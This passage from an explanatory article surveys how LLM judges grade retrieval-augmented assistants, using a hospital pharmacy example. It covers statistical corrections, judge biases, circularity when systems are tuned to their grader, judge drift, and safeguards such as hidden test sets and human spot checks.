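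| Added verdicts | Average error in accuracy | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 2.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.3 points | 11.5 points |

The limit on PPI++ explains this result well, although RAT is a different method. The published error rates imply a correlation of about 0.42 between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. At that correlation, PPI++ can narrow the interval by at most 9%, even with unlimited verdicts. RAT narrowed it by 8% with 5,000 verdicts.

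Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues report a similar result from a working system in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025). Their assistant helps an investment fund with due diligence, which involves examining the documents of companies the fund may buy. They asked it 121 questions in French, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer stayed on topic and whether its cited sources supported each sentence. They then used PPI++ to combine GPT-4o's judgments with human labels for a sample of the answers.

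| Support, by subject | Agreement with people | Agreement by chance | Human labels | Equivalent human labels with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 79% | 67% | 140 | 156 |
| IT | 80% | 73% | 141 | 142 |
| Human resources | 88% | 82% | 139 | 162 |

For the IT answers, 3,799 verdicts from the judge improved the estimate less than one extra human label would have. The judge did no better on relevance, where it scored these answers about twice as high as people did. Martinon and colleagues chose the labelled answers from clusters of similar ones, but PPI++ assumes a simple random sample, so the figures are approximate.

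They then simulated better judges. With 140 human labels, reducing the margin of error from 7 points to 4 would require a judge that agrees with people on 93% of sentences, which would give the same precision as 375 human labels alone. They warn that writing a good enough prompt may take longer than another session of labelling.

These results don't contradict ARES, which saved labels mostly by using one set for nine systems. The other two studies measured how much a judge adds to labels from the same system. Those two studies used older OpenAI models as judges, and a better judge would add more. The judge in the earlier pharmacy calibration example had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. For an assistant with 90% good replies, unlimited verdicts from that judge would make an estimate based on 200 human labels about as precise as one based on 450 human labels alone.

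### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reports based on LLM judges. Adapted to the pharmacy, it asks for:

- the quantity that the score estimates, such as the share of replies that keep a nurse within the dosing limits, and whether the score is raw or corrected
- the correction method, with the raw score beside the corrected one
- the number of human labels, how the testers chose them, and which assistant wrote the replies
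- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each assistant, with intervals
- the interval for the score, and whether it covers the choice of test questions, the limited number of labels, repeated runs of the judge, or all three
- for a comparison, the difference between the assistants and the difference in J, each with its own interval

The report should also name the judge's model version and prompt.

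For assistant A, the main result could read: "The judge passed 66% of 1,000 replies. After a Rogan-Gladen correction based on 100 good and 100 bad replies from the same assistant, we estimate that 60% were good (95% interval 50–70%). The judge's sensitivity was 0.9 and its specificity 0.7."

If J is low or differs between the assistants, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method with the most favourable result. If each assistant has its own calibration set and the judge's error rates are the same for both, B's 10-point lead has a margin of error of 13.5 points. The pharmacy should report that the test doesn't show which assistant is better, even though the judge passed 60 more of B's replies.

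## When do graders give a false picture of a system?

The corrections in the previous section assume that a judge makes the same mistakes on every system, at a constant rate. This fails if the judge's verdicts depend on something other than quality, if developers build the system around the judge, or if the judge, the documents or the questions change. Buggy checks and ambiguous tasks also distort scores, but developers can usually find those faults by reading a few failures. The faults covered in this section are harder to spot because each verdict looks reasonable on its own.

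### Order and length

Suppose the pharmacy shows a judge two replies to the same question and asks which is better. A judge that tends to choose the first reply will favour whichever assistant the harness lists first. Testers detect this by swapping the replies and asking again.

In recent models, order bias has become small when one answer is clearly better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs. Five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, not counting changes that also occur when the same prompt is repeated. Two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21. However, the bias appeared in all eight tested judges of a newer and much cheaper kind, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

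Order matters more when the answers are nearly equal. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between very similar summaries of the same length. Swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. These judges were older or smaller models, but order bias also varies among newer ones. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no order bias on summaries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary.

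The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the bias but can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of older open models, found conflicting verdicts on 55% of pairs. Zarei and colleagues reduced order disagreements by 44–65% when they let the judge declare a tie and made it assess each criterion before choosing. The pharmacy's safety judge avoids the problem because it grades one reply at a time.

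Length is harder to separate from quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful facts. In the same study of summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners were only 13–14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. They had to use code to count the words and send drafts back, because when the models were asked for a word count, their first drafts came within 10% of it only 7–60% of the time.

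The newest LLM judges may be biased against long answers. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with extra words, and all five judges from 2026 switched to the worse answer often enough to count as biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had instead rewarded padding. A team that corrects for a preference for long answers could therefore make its scores less accurate if its judge already penalises length.

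### Style and citations

Grounded answers contain citations, source names and quotations, which a judge may treat as signs of quality without checking them. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with added citation formatting in 85.8% of pairs with the same content, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Source names had the strongest effect, and extra length alone didn't explain it.

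Telling the judge to ignore citation formatting worked on answers with the same content, but it also led judges to overlook real differences in reasoning. The researchers made 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but only the plain one gave the complete reasoning, and two annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of them. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the plain answer essentially every time. Under the strictest instructions, it did so only 2% of the time and otherwise mostly declared a tie. A milder instruction to put correctness first reduced the rate at which Claude chose the plain answer to 71.5%.

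A two-step method preserved more of the real differences between the answers. A model first rewrote both answers as plain records of their claims and reasoning, and the judge then compared the records. Judges from three companies now chose the better answer 97–100% of the time. The method cost five to six times as much as a single call. Some of the judging may also have happened in the first step, because the model noted missing support in the records.

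Citations can also count against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues added invented references to the better of two answers, and judges from 2026 tended to favour it less as a result. Some of the references were implausible, so the judges may have been right. An emotional tone had a similar effect, although rewriting an answer to sound angry or cheerful may also make it less clear.

So order and formatting seem to matter most when a judge detects little difference in quality. The pharmacy could safely use a biased judge to reject a terrible assistant, but the same judge might choose between two good ones based on how they format their citations.

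### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge may also favour answers from its own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, with or without a grading rubric. The effect was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, for simulated conversations with patients.

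A judge that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best ones, so it is important to compare judges on the same answer. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the simplest measure made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, largely because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When they compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, judges from all four families favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Judges may therefore be rewarding familiar wording, though the result doesn't prove it.

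Other research suggests that some published estimates of self-preference are too high. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that when judges preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to see whether the judge would prefer that one too. With this comparison, half of the earlier results it re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

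A model that has learned a wrong fact will probably accept any answer that repeats it, including its own. This could explain part of the 1.22 places in the medical study, where the judges had no documents to check answers against. A judge that is given the right passage has less need to rely on what it learned in training.

### The Eval-Pair Matrix

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether judges overlook their own model's mistakes when they do have the documents. They started with 300 questions, each with a human-written answer and supporting passages. For each question, a language model chose one claim that the answer depended on and changed it in every passage where it appeared. For example, it changed a reported 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US to 35%.

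GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages. About half of their answers repeated the planted claim, which made them wrong when checked against the original passages. The same three models judged every answer against the originals, without being told what had changed. The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose alterations passed all validation checks.

For each answer, the researchers compared the judge from the same model with the other two judges. On answers that had adopted the false claim, the same-model judge caught the error 0.5 percentage points less often (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7), so there was no sign of a general tendency for judges to miss planted errors more often in their own model's answers. The results varied by model. Gemini caught 6 points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught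 nearly 4 points fewer, though the differences for GPT and Grok could be due to chance.

All three judges missed some errors. Together they caught 85% of the answers that repeated only the false claim, but only 67% of those that gave both the true and the false value. The pharmacy example, "40 mg a day, or 60 mg if symptoms persist", resembles the second group, so there is good reason to keep the separate check for a rival amount.

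On answers that had avoided the planted claim, the matching judge also reported an error 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two, but this result is harder to interpret. Selvam and Ghosh don't count it as leniency, because the answers could contain other errors that their labels didn't cover. A reviewer read 25 reports that the labels counted as false alarms and found 22 real errors, two mistaken labels and one unclear case. But if most such reports are right, a judge that makes fewer of them about its own model may be missing real errors. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 answers that judges had passed, but with a sample that small, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 10%.

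The study tested one model per company, and a language model wrote the labels. Its results still give the pharmacy some reason to worry less about self-preference when a judge compares a reply with a passage than when it picks the reply it prefers.

### Systems built around their grader

Suppose the pharmacy builds its judge into the assistant, so that the assistant delivers a reply only if the judge passes it. Of 100 draft replies, 60 are good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 54 good drafts and 12 bad ones. This raises the share of delivered replies that are good from 60% to 82%.

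The testers then grade the 66 delivered replies with the same judge. If it gives each reply the same verdict as before, it passes all of them, for a score of 100%. Its specificity on these replies is 0, because the only bad replies left are those it can't detect. Youden's J is therefore 0 too, and the Rogan-Gladen correction no longer works. This problem is called circularity.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Laura Dietz and colleagues measured circularity. They built a system, Crucible, that writes its own nuggets and assembles a report from sentences that match them. An automatic grader scored its reports on 19 requests, using nuggets that people had written without a model's help. Giving Crucible the grader's prompts raised its citation support by 18–20%, and giving it the official nuggets raised its nugget recall by 44–59%. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including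 recall and citation support.

The researchers don't regard those scores as real achievements. When they compared two of the reports themselves, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the optimised report's citations more faithful. Having every nugget is an extreme case, but a system can have some of them without cheating. Crucible produced at least one official nugget on its own, and such overlap is more likely if a model also drafts the official list.

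The team then entered versions of its system in several TREC tracks in 2025, including RAGTIME and the RAG Track. In RAGTIME, where the grader was automatic, filtering citations with that grader's own check raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. The approaches scored 0.97–0.99. In the RAG Track, where people graded the citations, support ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks used different questions and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the automatic scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish systems well, while human graders found large differences.

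Circularity can also affect tests of the search step. UMBRELA, which grades the relevance of passages in the TREC RAG Track, is an open-source reproduction of Bing's relevance grader, according to *UMBRELA* (2024). *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) simulated what would happen if every search system in the 2024 track used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results.

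Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking of systems and the human ranking was originally 0.89, and it fell to 0.63 in the simulation. That comparison exaggerates the drop, because the first figure covers all 75 systems and the second only the best 60. These figures compare the same numbers of systems:

| Systems compared | Original tau | After reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
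| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that the two rankings ordered differently rose from 8% to 18%. The rankings already agreed poorly on the best systems, so their agreement there could not drop as much. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA as the grader, but only 0.68–0.72 with human grades.

People consistently rated the systems better with reordering, just as the judge inside the pharmacy's assistant improved its replies. The pharmacy should therefore keep the judge as a filter and measure the result with something else. Dietz co-wrote both studies, so they aren't fully independent, but the mechanism needs only a grader that makes mistakes and a system that selects outputs the grader scores highly.

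### Drift

A model update can change a judge's scores even if the pharmacy never edits the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) graded the same research proposals with two consecutive versions of Mistral Small. The update replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new version also gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so a tester would still receive a full set of scores but couldn't use them to tell most proposals apart.

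Newer judges aren't always better. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, agreement with human marks improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of one model and successive releases of another, and found a robust improvement only between the smallest size and the next.

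Some changes to a judge come without a new version number. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated such a change by telling the same model to grade more harshly. The pharmacy can prevent some changes by fixing the judge's version where the provider allows it, and detect others by regularly regrading saved replies.

The documents and questions can change too. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions about adults correctly and 60% of questions about children. If children's questions rise from 10% to 40% of the total, its accuracy on the wards falls from 87% to 78%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Its accuracy on a fixed test set with the old mix would still be 87%. A test on last year's corpus also can't detect that the new dosing tables lost their columns when someone converted the PDFs.

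To find out why a score fell between January and June, the testers can change one thing at a time:

| Judge | Assistant | Corpus | Questions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | January | 80% |
| June | January | January | January | 73% |
| June | June | January | January | 74% |
| June | June | June | January | 68% |
| June | June | June | June | 67% |

The second row needs only the saved replies from January. For the last two rows, the pharmacists first have to update the accepted answers to match the June guidelines. In this example, the new judge accounts for 7 of the 13 points lost and the new documents for 6. One-point differences may be noise. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might blame the new assistant, which did no worse than the old one.

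The table explains the change in the score but doesn't show which judge is right. The pharmacists have to label some replies to find out whether the January judge was too lenient or the June judge is too strict.

### Should LLM judges replace human assessors?

Researchers who run search evaluations disagree about whether they still need human graders. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), the TREC RAG organisers compared UMBRELA's grades with those of NIST's assessors and found a tau of 0.89 across 75 systems. They concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace human ones for measuring how well whole runs perform. Letting people refine the model's grades did not increase agreement with fully human grading, so the organisers saw no obvious benefit in paying people to do this.

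For 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues combined the grades of several models and again found close agreement on whole runs. They call the method a reliable stand-in for human grading at that level, but acknowledge larger differences on single questions. (Nugget scores show the same pattern.)

Ian Soboroff of NIST, quoted by Clarke and Dietz, objects in principle that "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem", because a program that can decide which passages are relevant is itself a search system. If testers treat its grades as the truth, no system can score higher than a copy of the grader. A better system would lose points for finding a relevant passage that the grader wrongly rejected.

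Clarke and Dietz report that the system UMBRELA ranked first in the 2024 track came fifth with human grades. A run that Clarke's team had designed to appeal to LLM judges came fifth with UMBRELA's grades and 28th with human ones. They also point out that a 2023 study found similar overall agreement (tau 0.86) with GPT-3.5, but its researchers still warned against replacing people. Clarke and Dietz concede that some of the differences in 2024 may be noise, since assessors graded only 27 questions.

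Clarke and Dietz broadly reproduced the high overall agreement, and the organisers accept that it weakens on single questions. The two sides mainly disagree about what the agreement predicts. The organisers measured it on systems that mostly didn't use the grader's methods, whereas Clarke and Dietz ask what happens after developers adopt those methods. A judge that did well on the organisers' systems could still fail after that change.

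They also differ in how much they trust human labels. Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can say whether a passage is useful to people. The organisers found cases where they agreed with UMBRELA rather than the assessor, and they had no second set of human grades to show how much people disagree with each other. In the 2024 support study, an independent reader also agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors. These findings are a good reason to check human labels more carefully, but they don't solve the problem of circularity.

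Recent results don't suggest that automatic judges can replace people in grading whole answers. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, describes a contest to reproduce a human ranking of systems that write cited reports. The best automatic judge, the organisers' own, reached a tau of 0.64, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs of systems as people did. Ranking by report length alone reached 0.22, or about 61% of pairs.

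The organisers' evidence supports using a judge to compare systems whose developers didn't optimise for that judge, especially if the systems differ clearly. For the best systems, or any system tuned against the judge, Clarke and Dietz have the stronger argument. The pharmacy could use a judge to narrow ten commercial assistants down to three. It should have pharmacists grade a sample of replies before it chooses among the three, and grade another sample after months of work to improve the winner's score.

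### Which safeguards work?

Hiding test material from developers makes it harder for them to fit a system to its grader. *Insider Knowledge* recommends services that run the evaluation without showing developers its contents. The pharmacy could hide 100 of its 400 questions, along with their nuggets and the judge's prompt, and use them only before a release. But a system can still guess obvious nuggets, and developers learn a little about the hidden questions every time they see a score.

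Using a judge from a different model family reduces self-preference. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for grading and never using it in a system under test, but warns that the bias may persist because models share training data. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

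Panels do less to reduce errors that judges share. Lukassen and colleagues found that even their two kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

Human spot checks are the most direct way to find errors that all the judges miss, and they need few labels to detect a large distortion. In the example with the judge inside the assistant, 18% of the delivered replies are bad, although the automatic score is 100%. A pharmacist who reads 20 of these replies, chosen at random, has a 98% chance of finding at least one bad one. Measuring the rate of bad replies precisely would take hundreds of labels.

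Reading transcripts helps explain a suspicious score. Anyone who read the log of the pharmacy's assistant would see that the judge had already approved every reply. Similarly, when Selvam and Ghosh checked apparent false alarms, they found that most were correct reports of other errors.

By planting errors, testers can check the judge against known answers without labelling new replies each time. The pharmacists could take 50 good replies, give each a realistic mistake, such as the limit from version 6, and mix them into every grading run. If the judge normally catches 45 of them and suddenly catches 35, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the testers should stop using its scores until they find the cause. This method tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so when a pharmacist finds a new kind in a spot check, the testers can add examples of it.
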